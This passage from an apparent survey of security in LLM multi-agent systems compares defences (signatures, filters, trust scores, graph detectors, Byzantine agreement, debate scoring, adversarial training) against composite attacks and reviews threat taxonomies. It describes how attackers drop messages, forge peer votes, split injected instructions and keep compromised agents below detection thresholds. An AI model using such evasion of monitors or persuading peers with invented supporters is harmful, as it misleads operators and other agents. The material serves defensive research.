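Safin and colleagues tested the checks separately. The signed approval alone made no difference because the attacker held the signing key, while the list alone stopped every attack. They conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The signature would presumably also have stopped forged approvals from an attacker without the key, but they did not test this.

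The perfect score depends on the list having no errors or gaps. In the main tests, the list matched the labels the experimenters used to score the tasks, and a second list, written without those labels, happened to agree with them on all 60 tasks. A real company's rules would have gaps. For example, a rule that lets the hospital agent submit claims would allow a claim for 9,000 euros unless it also limited the amount.

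### What filters catch and what they block

Filters can catch the part of an attack that signatures miss, but they can also let attacks through or block harmless messages. Lun and colleagues used a language model to judge messages during Agent-in-the-Middle attacks. This filter cut the attack's average success rate to between 0 and 0.4 per cent in their tests on AutoGen and Camel. It blocked no harmless output in AutoGen, but up to 44.2 per cent in Camel. In MetaGPT, it only partly stopped the attack and used 35 times as many tokens as the undefended system.

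Chen and colleagues tried a simpler, fixed-rule filter that compares the list of requirements with the user's request before signing. It blocked every harmful decision caused by their injected lines. It also refused 11.1 to 45.8 per cent of ordinary requests, depending on the model, though some of those would have led to wrong decisions anyway. Chen and colleagues call this a best case because they took some of the filter's key phrases from the attacks.

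A filter can also let more legitimate tasks through. In another test by Safin and colleagues, a forged approval in a document led the validator to reject 49.1 per cent of legitimate tasks. A filter that removed the forged claim reduced this to 7.4 per cent. The validator's approval of unsafe tasks rose from 0 to 4.2 per cent, perhaps because the clumsy forgery had served as a warning, but the list of permitted actions still stopped those tasks.

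Even a filter that recognises every instruction leaves several gaps. MAST's false quantities contain no instruction, and an attacker can split content across messages so that each part looks harmless. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also overload a filter that many agents share and hold up all of them.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour instead of suspicious text, so it may catch some attacks that filters miss. It needs a reliable record of normal behaviour, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that current frameworks for deploying agents don't keep such records across sessions. A patient attacker who stays close to the normal pattern may also avoid detection.

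### Noticing a lost message

None of Paul and Nandy's defences is designed to catch a missing message, although anomaly detection might detect an unusual silence. A valid signature shows that a message is intact, but the recipient can't check the signature of a message that never arrives.

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing message. The hotel agent's software numbers each message to the orchestrator and includes the number in the signed content, so an attacker can't renumber the remaining messages. If numbers 5 and 7 arrive, number 6 is missing or late. No later number follows the last message in a series, so the sender also waits for a signed acknowledgement and resends the message if none arrives. If only the acknowledgement was lost, the recipient uses the number to discard the duplicate. A deadline covers the case where nothing arrives at all. For tasks that pass through many agents,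 the signed execution trace from Laws and colleagues extends the idea to the whole route.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents cope with such faults by making messages disappear, arrive late or arrive incomplete in three AutoGen workflows, on tasks such as web administration and software repair. The faults imitated accidents, not attacks. Of the failures with full detection records, 20.7 per cent were silent, meaning that the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. None of the failures was silent when a message with results for the next agent disappeared entirely, but 76.2 per cent were silent when the message arrived with some of its content missing.

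Signing would make many of those silent failures visible, because cutting part of a signed message invalidates the signature. It wouldn't help if the sender had left the content out. For example, a compromised hotel agent can omit the cheapest room and still number and sign every message correctly.

Detecting a loss is also easier than repairing it. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents checked whether the evidence they received was sound and requested it again if not. A workflow with a single path recovered in all 18 runs when a fault corrupted only the first delivery, but in none when the fault also affected the repeated deliveries. A workflow with a second path succeeded in all 18 runs until the fault reached that path too. An attacker who controls a link can interfere with every attempt to resend a message over it, so the runs without recovery are the better guide to an attack.

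### When stopping half an attack is enough

The evidence suggests the following match between an attacker's actions and the defences.

| Attacker's action | Main defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Alter or forge a message | Signatures | Rejecting the altered message removes it |
| Replay an old message | Nonces | Copies accepted after the recipient loses its record of nonces |
| Drop or delay a message | Sequence numbers, acknowledgements, deadlines | Recovery needs a working path |
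| Plant an instruction | Filters | Split instructions and false facts |
| Misuse a compromised agent | Restricted tools and lists of permitted actions | Harm within the agent's permissions |

Whether an operator needs defences against both halves of a composite attack depends on how the halves relate. Let c be the probability that the channel attack does its part and i the probability that the injection does, and suppose they are independent. If the attacker needs both,

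P(success) = c × i.

If either is enough,

P(success) = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − i).

In an invented example where c and i are both 0.8, the attack succeeds 64 per cent of the time if it needs both halves and 96 per cent of the time if either half is enough. If message signing cuts c to 0.08, the first rate falls to 6.4 per cent, but the second falls only to about 82 per cent.

One composite attack forces a call to fail and then answers the retry from a substitute agent. It needs both steps to plant false content. Signed replies block only the second step, so the operator loses the result but doesn't receive a false one.

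The debate attack that Cui and Du proposed is harder to stop with signatures, even when it needs both forged votes and lost messages. An attacker who can't alter an honest agent's signed answer without detection can still change one character so that the recipient rejects it, which has the same effect on the tolerance margin as dropping the message. Recipients would have to treat the missing vote as a reason to wait or resend, instead of continuing with the votes they have.

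In Chen and colleagues' unsigned system, either attack is enough on its own. On gemma-4-12b, altering the list in transit led to harmful decisions in 91.7 per cent of tasks, and injecting a line beforehand did so in 100 per cent. They didn't test the two together, but even a combined attack that always worked would have an interaction effect of 100 − 91.7 − 100 + 16.7 = −75 percentage points. Signing the list stops the first attack, but injection still leads to harmful decisions in 97.2 per cent of tasks, so an attacker capable of both would use injection.

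Agent-in-the-Middle delivers its instruction through the communication channel, so end-to-end signatures stop this form of the attack. The attacker may then place the same text in a web page that the victim retrieves, where only a filter or a limit on the victim's actions can stop it. If a filter blocks the instruction but the messages are unsigned, the attacker can still change a price or a date in them.

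## Trust scores, anomaly detection and fault-tolerant voting

Signatures and lists of permitted actions don't show whether a message is true. Other defences assess agents based on what they write and how the group behaves. For example, the anomaly detector in Paul and Nandy's six-agent test analysed patterns of messages.

### Trust scores from attention weights

*To trust or not to trust* scores messages by attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes the task, the conversation so far and the new message. The software then reads the weights from the last token to each token of the message. If one attention head in one layer gives the n tokens of a message the weights α₁ to αₙ, its value for the message is their geometric mean:

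(α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n).

Averaging over the layers gives one number for each of the model's 32 heads. Untrustworthy messages tended to receive more attention, and different heads responded to different faults.

Six small classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message fails on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity or language quality. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message. The factual classifier is the weakest. With a single threshold, it catches 91 per cent of false messages but also flags 33 per cent of the others. The system therefore sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with Google Search.

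The tests covered the denial-of-service version of Agent-in-the-Middle and three other attacks. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile, AutoInject puts errors into an agent's messages, and NetSafe spreads misinformation. The table gives the results, in per cent, for physics questions in a complete graph of four agents.

| Attack and measure | No defence | Trust scores |
|---|---|---|
| None, wrong answers | 39.6 | 42.6 |
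| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusals | 94.6 | 23.5 |
| AutoTransform, wrong answers | 68.3 | 47.9 |
| AutoInject, wrong answers | 74.5 | 49.1 |
| NetSafe, wrong answers | 63.9 | 46.8 |

With the defence in place, the last three attacks raised the error rate by only 4 to 7 points. Across all 12 combinations of task and topology, refusals under Agent-in-the-Middle fell from 73.5–94.6 per cent to 14.1–24.8 per cent.

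Agent-in-the-Middle delivers an injection through the channel, so this defence is one of the few tested on a composite attack. But the measure counts only refusals, and the system may still give a wrong answer to a task it no longer refuses. None of the attacks removed messages.

The defence flagged 6.7 to 9.6 per cent of messages in attack-free tasks that the system solved correctly. In the paper's results, the error rate rose by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points, and by more than 2 points in half of the 12 settings, although the paper states that the loss of accuracy was below 2 per cent. Scoring a message took 0.41 seconds, compared with 11.71 seconds for prompting a model to rate it.

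### Removing the victim

The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes an agent if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries fail. In the tests, this rule removed every compromised agent, and it removed no agents when there was no attack. Refusals under Agent-in-the-Middle fell to 2.5 per cent or less.

In that attack, however, the attacker is outside the system and rewrites the messages sent to an honest agent, so the system removes the victim. The paper counts this removal as a correct detection in its tests on MetaGPT, but the attacker still controls the link and may be able to target another agent. In a chain, removing the victim also breaks the route unless the software reconnects the victim's neighbours. An attacker who only wants to stop the work could therefore use the trust record to expel honest agents.

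A hostile agent can also stay below the 80 per cent threshold. If the filter catches 85 per cent of its malicious messages and wrongly flags 8 per cent of its harmless ones, an agent that attacks half the time will have a failure rate of about 47 per cent. It would keep its place, though the filter would still stop most of its attacks.

The paper discusses attackers who know about the defence but does not test any. It describes crafting messages to pass the filter as unrealistic, because the attacker would need access to the trust system to optimise them. That may overstate the difficulty. The scoring model is public and the paper links to its data and code, so an attacker could build a copy and test messages on it.

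### Detectors that model the system as a graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the whole group of agents at the end of each round. It represents each agent as a node with a numerical summary of what the agent has written, and each link by a summary of the messages sent along it. A graph neural network, which combines each node's data with that of its neighbours, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. The software then cuts the outgoing links of suspected agents.

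The tests covered prompt injection, malicious tools and false memories. The success rate here is the percentage of agents that behave wrongly or maliciously. The table shows it for a star topology after three rounds, without and with the defence.

| Model | Prompt injection, common-sense questions | Tool attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.8 → 29.1 | 40.2 → 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 41.0 → 29.1 | 6.7 → 0.8 |
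| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 → 34.0 | 70.7 → 49.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 56.9 → 30.3 | 16.7 → 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.4 → 29.1 | 67.9 → 25.0 |

Before any discussion, 25 to 32 per cent of agents already answered the common-sense questions wrongly. Relative to that baseline, the defence removed most of the spread of wrong answers. But it made tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku more successful in all four topologies, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The detector may have misjudged these agents because Wang and colleagues trained it on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents. It did transfer to larger groups. After training on groups of eight agents, it reduced the attack success rate in a group of 65 from 50.8 to 11.5 per cent.

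The main results don't include the number of honest agents that lost their links. This matters because cutting an honest agent's links affects its peers in the same way as an attacker dropping its messages. In a debate, the group loses a correct answer, which reduces its margin for tolerating faulty agents. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the detector can't prevent the first compromise, because it works from messages that agents have already exchanged.

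G-Safeguard's experiments did not include lost or altered messages. Their effect would depend on whether the detector records messages when they are sent or when they arrive. If it records them when they are sent, it would still have the text of a dropped message, but in an Agent-in-the-Middle attack it would record the harmless original while the victim received the altered version. If it records them on arrival, it would have the altered version but miss dropped messages. Comparing the two records would expose both kinds of interference, but G-Safeguard does not do this.

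According to *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026), detectors that convert messages into numerical summaries may achieve high detection rates only because the test attacks were written in a distinctive way. Three attacks that stayed closer to normal text were harder to distinguish from it. *SAIGuard* (2026) simulates how a message would affect the group before delivering it. If the message looks risky, the software cleans or rewrites it instead of isolating the sender, which would spare an honest agent whose messages an attacker had altered.

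### An overseer with access to every trace

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models tool calls as well as messages. Its monitor builds a graph from the agents' runtime logs. It checks the nodes for agents or tools that act outside their role, checks the edges for injected instructions, and compares paths, which are sequences of steps, with known attacks. The monitor's language model then raises an alert that traces the problem to its source, and unclear cases go to a human.

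The evidence is two case studies. In an email assistant, the monitor detected one message that tricked the assistant into forwarding a malicious link and another that extracted calendar details. In Magentic-One, it detected a file with instructions to run a script that uploaded private data. The file also appears to have contained an invented conversation in which the user approved the script, a forgery much like the fake peers in MAD-Spear. The study reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measured overhead, and it does not test any channel attacks.

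The email attacks took the same path as ordinary emails, from the classifier to the agent that writes replies, so detecting them depended on checking the content. Treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause many false alarms, so security experts have to review the list of suspicious paths.

SentinelAgent's threat model assumes that the monitor is trustworthy and has full access to the logs. If an attacker drops a message between agents but the sender's log still arrives, the assumption still holds, and the monitor could detect that the message has no matching receipt. But if a remote agent's owner doesn't share logs, or the attacker also blocks them, the monitor's record of the path is incomplete. For example, a log that ends before the email tool sends anything could look like a harmless task still in progress.

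### Why four participants can tolerate one fault

Fault-tolerant agreement takes a different approach, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the hostile agent. When messages can arrive late, the classical condition for N agents with f Byzantine ones among them is a strict minimum:

N ≥ 3f + 1.

Suppose four agents, one of them Byzantine, have to choose between two flights, and they book a flight only if three agents sign for it. Booking both flights would take two groups of three signers. Any two such groups share at least two agents, and at least one of those is honest. An honest agent signs for only one flight, so the agents can't book both.

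Three agents can't manage this. If all three must sign, the Byzantine agent can block every booking by staying silent. If two signatures are enough, it can sign for one flight with the first honest agent and for the other flight with the second. In general, a decision needs 2f + 1 signatures, and when N = 3f + 1 any two such groups overlap in at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members, which is one more than the number of Byzantine agents.

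If a channel attacker also isolates one of the three honest agents, only two honest signatures can arrive. The Byzantine agent can then prevent a decision by refusing to sign, but it still can't get two conflicting flights booked. To guarantee a decision, the designers would have to count the isolated agent as a second fault, which requires seven agents. The simple debate in MAD-Spear has no such threshold and adopts the majority answer among those it has.

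### Free-text answers and shared mistakes

The signatures count towards the same decision only if they refer to exactly the same value. Two honest language-model agents can give the same answer in different words, so the software has to decide which texts are equivalent. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried treating explanations as compatible if their embeddings pointed in similar directions.

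The honest explanations varied too much for this to work. A tenth of them were more than 57 degrees from the centre of the honest group, while the limit for acceptance was 37 degrees. Some attacks were written to evade detection by keeping the majority's verdict but giving corrupted reasoning, and 90 per cent of these fell within the limit. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest explanations by a factor of about twenty without bringing the attacks closer to the centre, so the attacks could be distinguished from honest explanations.

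Xu and colleagues' own protocol also had a flaw that let a valid certificate support the wrong answer. Of eight honest agents, five judged the evidence for a claim insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. Two Byzantine agents joined the minority, and the tie-break rule favoured "support". Those five votes were enough for a certificate, so the honest agents' minority verdict won. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a margin of at least one vote, which lowered the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most 2 percentage points.

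Even a flawless protocol can only guarantee that agents agree, not that their answer is correct. Four copies of one model may all misunderstand a question in the same way and agree on the same wrong answer. The formula still holds if designers count honest mistakes as faults, but they can't assume that only one agent in four will fail when all four share a model. Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Anand and Pappas in which language-model agents failed to converge under conditions where classical theory guarantees convergence.

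### Judging each neighbour's answer

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) try to keep honest agents from being misled, rather than requiring exact agreement. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent answers the question and scores its own answer. The agents then exchange answers, and each scores those it receives with its own model. An agent discards up to F of the answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer using the rest. In the tests, agents repeated this for six rounds.

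An agent needs enough neighbours to still have useful information after discarding answers. Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. If no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours, each agent keeps at least one neighbour's answer, and every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer it received from a reliable agent. Discarding answers also can't split the network into isolated parts.

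These guarantees apply to the scores and do not ensure that the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues identify a likely failure mode in which an overconfident agent gives correct answers low scores and discards them.

The experiments used seven agents with F = 3, although the classical formula allows only two faults among seven. In most tests, the three potentially faulty agents were two honest but weak agents and one adversary. The comparison method, CP-WBFT, weights each answer by the agent's reported confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after discussion in a complete graph.

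| Benchmark, strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| MATH sample, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common-sense sample, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The adversary sent wrong answers and always reported full confidence. Reporting full confidence defeats CP-WBFT by design but has no effect on SAC, which ignores reported confidence. The test included no prompt injection or channel attack, and Lee and colleagues note that they tried only this adversarial behaviour.

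SAC prevented the collapse, but discussion still made the strong agents slightly less accurate on four of the five benchmarks. The weak agents usually improved. On HMMT-25, four strong agents faced three adversaries, and all four began with the right answer to every problem. A simple vote before discussion would therefore have been right every time. After six rounds of SAC, the honest majority was right on 93.3 per cent of problems.

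The method needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Seven agents running six rounds make 91 calls per question, compared with seven for the simple vote. Networks that tolerate more faults also need more links, which makes each call longer.

### Lost messages and the fault limit

SAC's guarantee does not cover lost messages in a network that only just meets its robustness condition. Removing up to k incoming links from each agent can lower a network's robustness by k. With F = 3, the network must be 4-robust, and this may drop to 1, the minimum that keeps it connected, when each agent discards three answers. If a channel attacker blocks one more link to each agent, the robustness may fall to 0 and the guarantee no longer holds. To also tolerate k blocked links per agent, a network would need to be (F + 1 + k)-robust. Lee and colleagues did not test this case.

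*Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) simulated malicious agents and blocked links together, for agents that exchange numbers instead of text. When a link was blocked, the receiving agent got a zero instead of its neighbour's value. Without the paper's protective policy, all honest agents ended up at zero. The paper explains that blocked links can make some honest agents behave like faulty ones, which may push the number of faults beyond what the method tolerates. With the policy, the honest agents reached agreement despite both attacks. Because the agents were simple programs, the result supports this mechanism but doesn't show how often it would affect language models.

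### Scoring the whole debate

Free-MAD, the debate method by Cui and colleagues, doesn't require agents to agree. Ordinary code scores every answer given during the debate and selects the one with the highest total. Each initial answer earns 20 points. In later rounds, an answer gains 20 points when an agent keeps it, gains 30 when an agent adopts it, and loses 25 when an agent abandons it. In round k, the code divides these points by k + 1, so later changes count for less.

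Suppose three honest agents start with the right answer and a compromised agent gives a wrong one. The table shows the result after one round.

| Honest agents who switch | Votes, right to wrong | Free-MAD score, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3–1 | 90–30 |
| 1 | 2–2 | 67.5–45 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 45–60 |

The scores break the tie in favor of the right answer, but they don't help once two agents have switched. The method treats a change of mind as a sign of better reasoning, a poor assumption when an attacker caused the change. One version of Free-MAD therefore also prompts agents to look for flaws in their peers' reasoning and to switch only if their own answer is clearly wrong.

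After one round of debate, this version averaged 64.4 per cent accuracy over eight benchmarks, compared with 61.4 per cent for the version without the special prompt. Majority voting instead of the scoring gave 55.7 per cent with the prompt and 54.1 per cent without it, so most of the gain came from the scoring. These tests used older models, including Qwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3. One round of Free-MAD matched or beat two rounds of ordinary debate and used barely more output tokens than one ordinary round. The special prompt lowered accuracy on logic and knowledge questions.

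Cui and colleagues tested Free-MAD against a channel attack that kept some agents from receiving replies. Free-MAD's accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes rose, whereas majority voting became less accurate. An isolated agent tends to keep its first answer, which continues to earn points. They did not include prompt injection in their main experiments, although they argue that majority voting is vulnerable to it.

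The test also doesn't cover the composite attack that Cui and Du proposed, which would block only the correct replies and let forged votes through. An agent that receives nothing, as in the test, can't be misled by forged votes. Free-MAD's code gives each agent one set of points no matter how many fake peers its message includes, which is similar to counting one vote per verified sender. But the fake peers could still persuade honest agents to switch to the false answer, and the code would then reward it.

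### Training agents to resist persuasion

The defence in *Persuasion from Within* changes the agents themselves. It first runs debates with a malicious insider and collects the points at which honest agents came under pressure. The honest agents' model then generates several replies at each point. A reply is labelled consistent if it gives the answer the agent gave in a debate without the attack, and swayed otherwise. Fine-tuning on pairs of these replies teaches the model to prefer the consistent ones.

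The study compares this defence with CP-WBFT, SAC and W-MSR, a classical method that filters out extreme values. Three honest agents on Qwen3.5-9B debated 400 difficult multiple-choice questions with one insider. The table gives the honest agents' final accuracy.

| Defence | No attack | Insider present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
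| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

SAC did much worse here than in its own tests, probably because the insider argued for its answers. If an argument convinces an agent's model, the same model is likely to give it a high score. MADBench's honest agents seldom switched, but its attackers had no comparable training in persuasion. In a second task, where agents had to agree on a position along a line, SAC lowered the rate of agreement from 45.8 to 25.1 per cent when there was no attack.

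Adversarial training also protected against a persuader from another study, raising accuracy under that attack from 42.8 to 68.1 per cent. The trained agents had learned only from an earlier version of the study's own insider, so they hadn't simply memorised the attacks in the test. But the study did not retrain the insider against the trained agents, and an attacker who did so might find new weaknesses. The defence also requires fine-tuning the agents' model, which the operator of a remote agent may not allow.

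The insider could only send messages as a normal member, so the study tested persuasion by a hostile agent but not interference with the channel. The training rewards agents for keeping the answer they gave without an attack, even if that answer was wrong. This did no visible harm when every agent had the full question, as accuracy without an attack rose by 2.4 points. It may cause trouble in tasks where each agent holds only some of the facts, because an agent then has to change its answer when a peer supplies a missing one. The study did not test whether the trained agents still do this.

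## How these threats are categorised

Operators choosing among these defences often start from a published list of threats, but the lists classify Agent-in-the-Middle differently. Cui and Du divide attacks on multi-agent systems into jailbreaks, which lead agents to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, which make agents serve the attacker's aims instead of doing their own tasks. They classify Agent-in-the-Middle as a prompt injection. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places it among attacks on communication channels, which disrupt the transmission and routing of messages.

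The attack designed by He and colleagues enters through the link between two agents and takes effect as an instruction, so it can correctly be categorised in two ways. Cui and Du categorise it by its effect on the agent, which ends up following the attacker. The survey by Wang and colleagues categorises it by its point of entry, the link.

How Agent-in-the-Middle is classified matters for the debate composite, in which forged votes coincide with lost messages, because Cui and Du cite it as their example of the attack on the channel. If it is a prompt injection, the composite is just two prompt injections, and an operator might conclude that a good filter is enough. Cui and Du avoid this problem by relabelling it a communication attack when they discuss the composite. He and colleagues use the same label in their own title, and *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*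 also lists it under communication attacks.

Sorting by entry point still leaves ambiguity. Wang and colleagues' survey has a separate class for attacks on message content, which includes instructions that agents "receive through communication channels". Agent-in-the-Middle also meets that definition, but the survey lists it elsewhere as an interference attack.

### Entry points

Many schemes first sort attacks by how they enter the system. Paul and Nandy, for example, use 14 vectors to group attacks by how the text arrives, and Bappy and colleagues use three boundaries to group them by which check is missing. Ferrag and colleagues use four domains: input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and protocol vulnerabilities. These domains don't follow a single principle, since input manipulation is a way into a system and loss of privacy is a result of an attack.

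In the debate composite, the planted web page is clearly input manipulation. The lost messages are harder to place. The protocol domain covers exploits of MCP, A2A and similar standards, but a debate built on SoM passes answers through its own software, and an attacker can drop a packet without exploiting a protocol flaw. Ferrag and colleagues use the word "composite", but for backdoors hidden in a model. Their summary of published success rates covers eight attacks, none of them on a protocol.

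An entry point is also a poor guide to what the attacker can do next. An attacker on the network path may be able to rewrite every message or only to discard encrypted ones, and these two cases need different defences.

### The Dolev-Yao attacker

Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced the classical model of a powerful network attacker in a 1983 paper on public-key protocols. In the form that protocol designers now use, the attacker controls the whole network and can read, alter, drop, delay, forge and redirect messages. The attacker can also take part as an ordinary user. The one limit is that the attacker can't break the cryptography.

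Here {m}k stands for message m encrypted with a secret key k. An attacker who has both m and k can produce {m}k, and one who has {m}k and k can recover m. An attacker who has only {m}k can store it, send it again or throw it away, but learns nothing about the content of m. A protocol keeps m secret in this model if no sequence of permitted steps gives the attacker m. Similarly, only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature.

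Proofs of secrecy and authentication in this model don't guarantee that a message will arrive, so they offer no protection against the lost messages in the debate composite.

The model also assumes that honest participants follow a fixed procedure, which language-model agents don't. An analyst can represent prompt injection by treating the injected agent as a dishonest participant, which the model allows. The debate composite then consists of a network attacker and one dishonest participant. But the model still can't represent what happens to the other agents, which change their answers because a message persuaded them, even though nobody has compromised them or their keys.

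The composite attack also needs a much weaker channel attacker than the Dolev-Yao model assumes, since the attacker only has to drop messages, not read them. Designers can safely assume a stronger attacker when they want to prove that a system is secure, but that assumption can make an attack seem less practical than it is.

### Position and knowledge

Attackers with the same powers can differ in what they know. Agent-in-the-Middle works without knowledge of how the agents are connected, whereas the fragmented prompts in *Agents Under Siege* require that knowledge. Cui and Du let their attacker inject any agent, up to a limit, and expect the attacker to prefer agents with stronger reasoning. The attacker can act on that preference only if they can find out which model each agent runs on.

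The attacker's position also matters. A channel attacker on the link to one agent can hide messages only from that agent, while one who controls a message broker can hide them from every agent. A scheme with a single category for "interception" groups the two together, although the second attacker could change a majority vote much more easily.

### Layers and time

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* criticises schemes based on attack type because they don't show a designer where to put a defence. It instead sorts threats by the part of the system under attack, using seven layers: the model itself, planning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the wider ecosystem and governance. A second scale classes attacks by how long they take to develop, which may be within one model call, within one session or across several sessions. Its last class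 covers attacks hidden in a model's weights or training data and harm that has no identifiable payload.

The survey puts prompt injection in the tool layer, so the debate composite belongs in two cells, tools and coordination. Both are within one session because a debate runs over several rounds. A malicious web page that stays online could spoil a new debate every day, but this would not count as a cross-session attack, because the survey reserves that class for attacks that write to an agent's memory.

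The survey also presents a theorem that a defence at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. This is a good argument against relying on a single filter, but it applies poorly to composite attacks, because the injection doesn't stay in one layer. For example, counting one vote per verified sender is a defence at the coordination layer, but it limits the damage from an instruction that entered through a web page.

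Hossain and colleagues use four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. They place prompt injection in perception, and lost messages would fall under interaction. To check that others could apply the scheme, a second reviewer classified 15 of their 85 papers and agreed with the first on 94 per cent of vulnerability labels. The reviewers presumably made several judgements per paper, since 15 single labels can't produce that percentage. One person coded all 116 papers in the seven-layer survey, which acknowledges that it has no such check. Neither survey shows whether two readers would classify a composite attack the same way.

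### Goals and spread

Security engineers often classify attacks by whether the attacker aims to compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, as Laws and colleagues did for hostile agents that relay work. For example, an attack that makes a debate between agents end with a wrong answer compromises integrity.

Cui and Du define the attacker's goal more broadly. They call a debate finite if the agents are certain to agree on the correct answer within a set number of rounds, and infinite if they may never do so. The attacker tries to turn a finite debate into an infinite one while compromising as few agents as possible. This succeeds if the agents quickly agree on a wrong answer or if they never stop arguing, although the second outcome is a loss of availability. Their main experiments stopped after three rounds and counted wrong final answers, so they provide little evidence about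 endless debates.

Schemes also need to distinguish the spread of an instruction from the spread of its effects. In *Prompt Infection*, agents pass on the malicious instruction itself. In the debate composite, the instruction to invent peers stays with one agent, and the others receive only its false answers and supporting claims. A search for copies of the original instruction would find only one infected agent, even if the whole group had adopted its answer.

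### Who is able to respond

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) categorises deployments rather than attacks. Its framework, prepared for the Australian government, has three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

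The debate composite can occur in any tier, but the possible responses depend on the tier. A company that runs all four agents could change its software to number messages and count one vote per sender. Four companies with one agent each would first have to agree on keys, acknowledgements and a rule for missing replies. In an open environment, nobody could require the other participants to adopt such a rule. Reid and colleagues focus on failures between agents and treat single-agent failures as background. The lost messages and the false majority fit that focus better than the injection that started the attack.

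### OWASP's lists

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 on 9 December 2025. Three entries bear on the debate composite. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrate each in a line:

- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: spoofed messages misdirected whole groups of agents.
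- ASI08, Cascading Failures: false signals passed through automated pipelines and did more damage as they went.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten risks "are not theoretical". They name an incident or exploit for six of them, including ASI01, but not for ASI07 or ASI08.

The planted instruction is an example of ASI01, and the invented peers resemble the spoofing in ASI07. Dropped messages fit ASI07 less well. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines ASI07 as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages because of weak authentication or integrity checks, but an attacker can drop a message even when both checks are strong. An operator who strengthened the checks might therefore wrongly consider the problem solved.

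Microsoft defines ASI08, which could be mistaken for a category of composite attacks, as a single fault that spreads until it affects the whole system. This definition would cover a wrong answer that passes from one agent to the next, but not the combination of two attacks that produced it.

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a longer catalogue of 17 threats, puts planted instructions under T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation. It puts both forged votes and interference with messages under T12, Agent Communication Poisoning, but in separate scenarios. In one, the attacker forges consensus messages to exploit the agents' trust in each other. In another, the attacker intercepts, alters or delays messages to make the system less efficient. The catalogue doesn't describe an attacker delaying honest messages to make the forged consensus more convincing.

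One remedy for T12 is to require several agents to agree before an important decision. In a debate, the attack corrupts that agreement. A second group of agents with its own sources and channels could provide a useful check, but asking the same group to confirm its answer would not.

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same family of threats to systems with several agents. It uses MAESTRO, Huang's method for examining the weaknesses in each layer of a system and how the layers interact (*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, 2025).

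Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) propose 17 additions in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. They judge that the guide omits ten and only partly covers seven. Two of the additions describe the forged votes better than anything in OWASP's own lists. "Multi-Agent Context Confusion" is a model's failure to keep text from different agents separate, so it can mistake three solutions in one message for solutions from three peers. "Affective Prompt Framing" covers persuasion by tone, confidence or claimed authority, such as the hundred supporters the compromised agent invents.

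A third addition, "Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Exploits", comes closest to covering combinations. It concerns harm that arises only when an attacker coordinates several agents, each of which behaves acceptably alone. In one example, one model writes code and a jailbroken one supplies unsafe wording, and neither detects the problem in what they produce together. The debate composite differs because it combines two attacks rather than several agents, and its compromised agent is already misbehaving before any message goes missing.

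### The debate composite under each scheme

The table applies each scheme's definitions to the two halves of the attack. Of these sources, only Cui and Du, who proposed the composite attack, classify it directly, so some labels are a matter of judgement.
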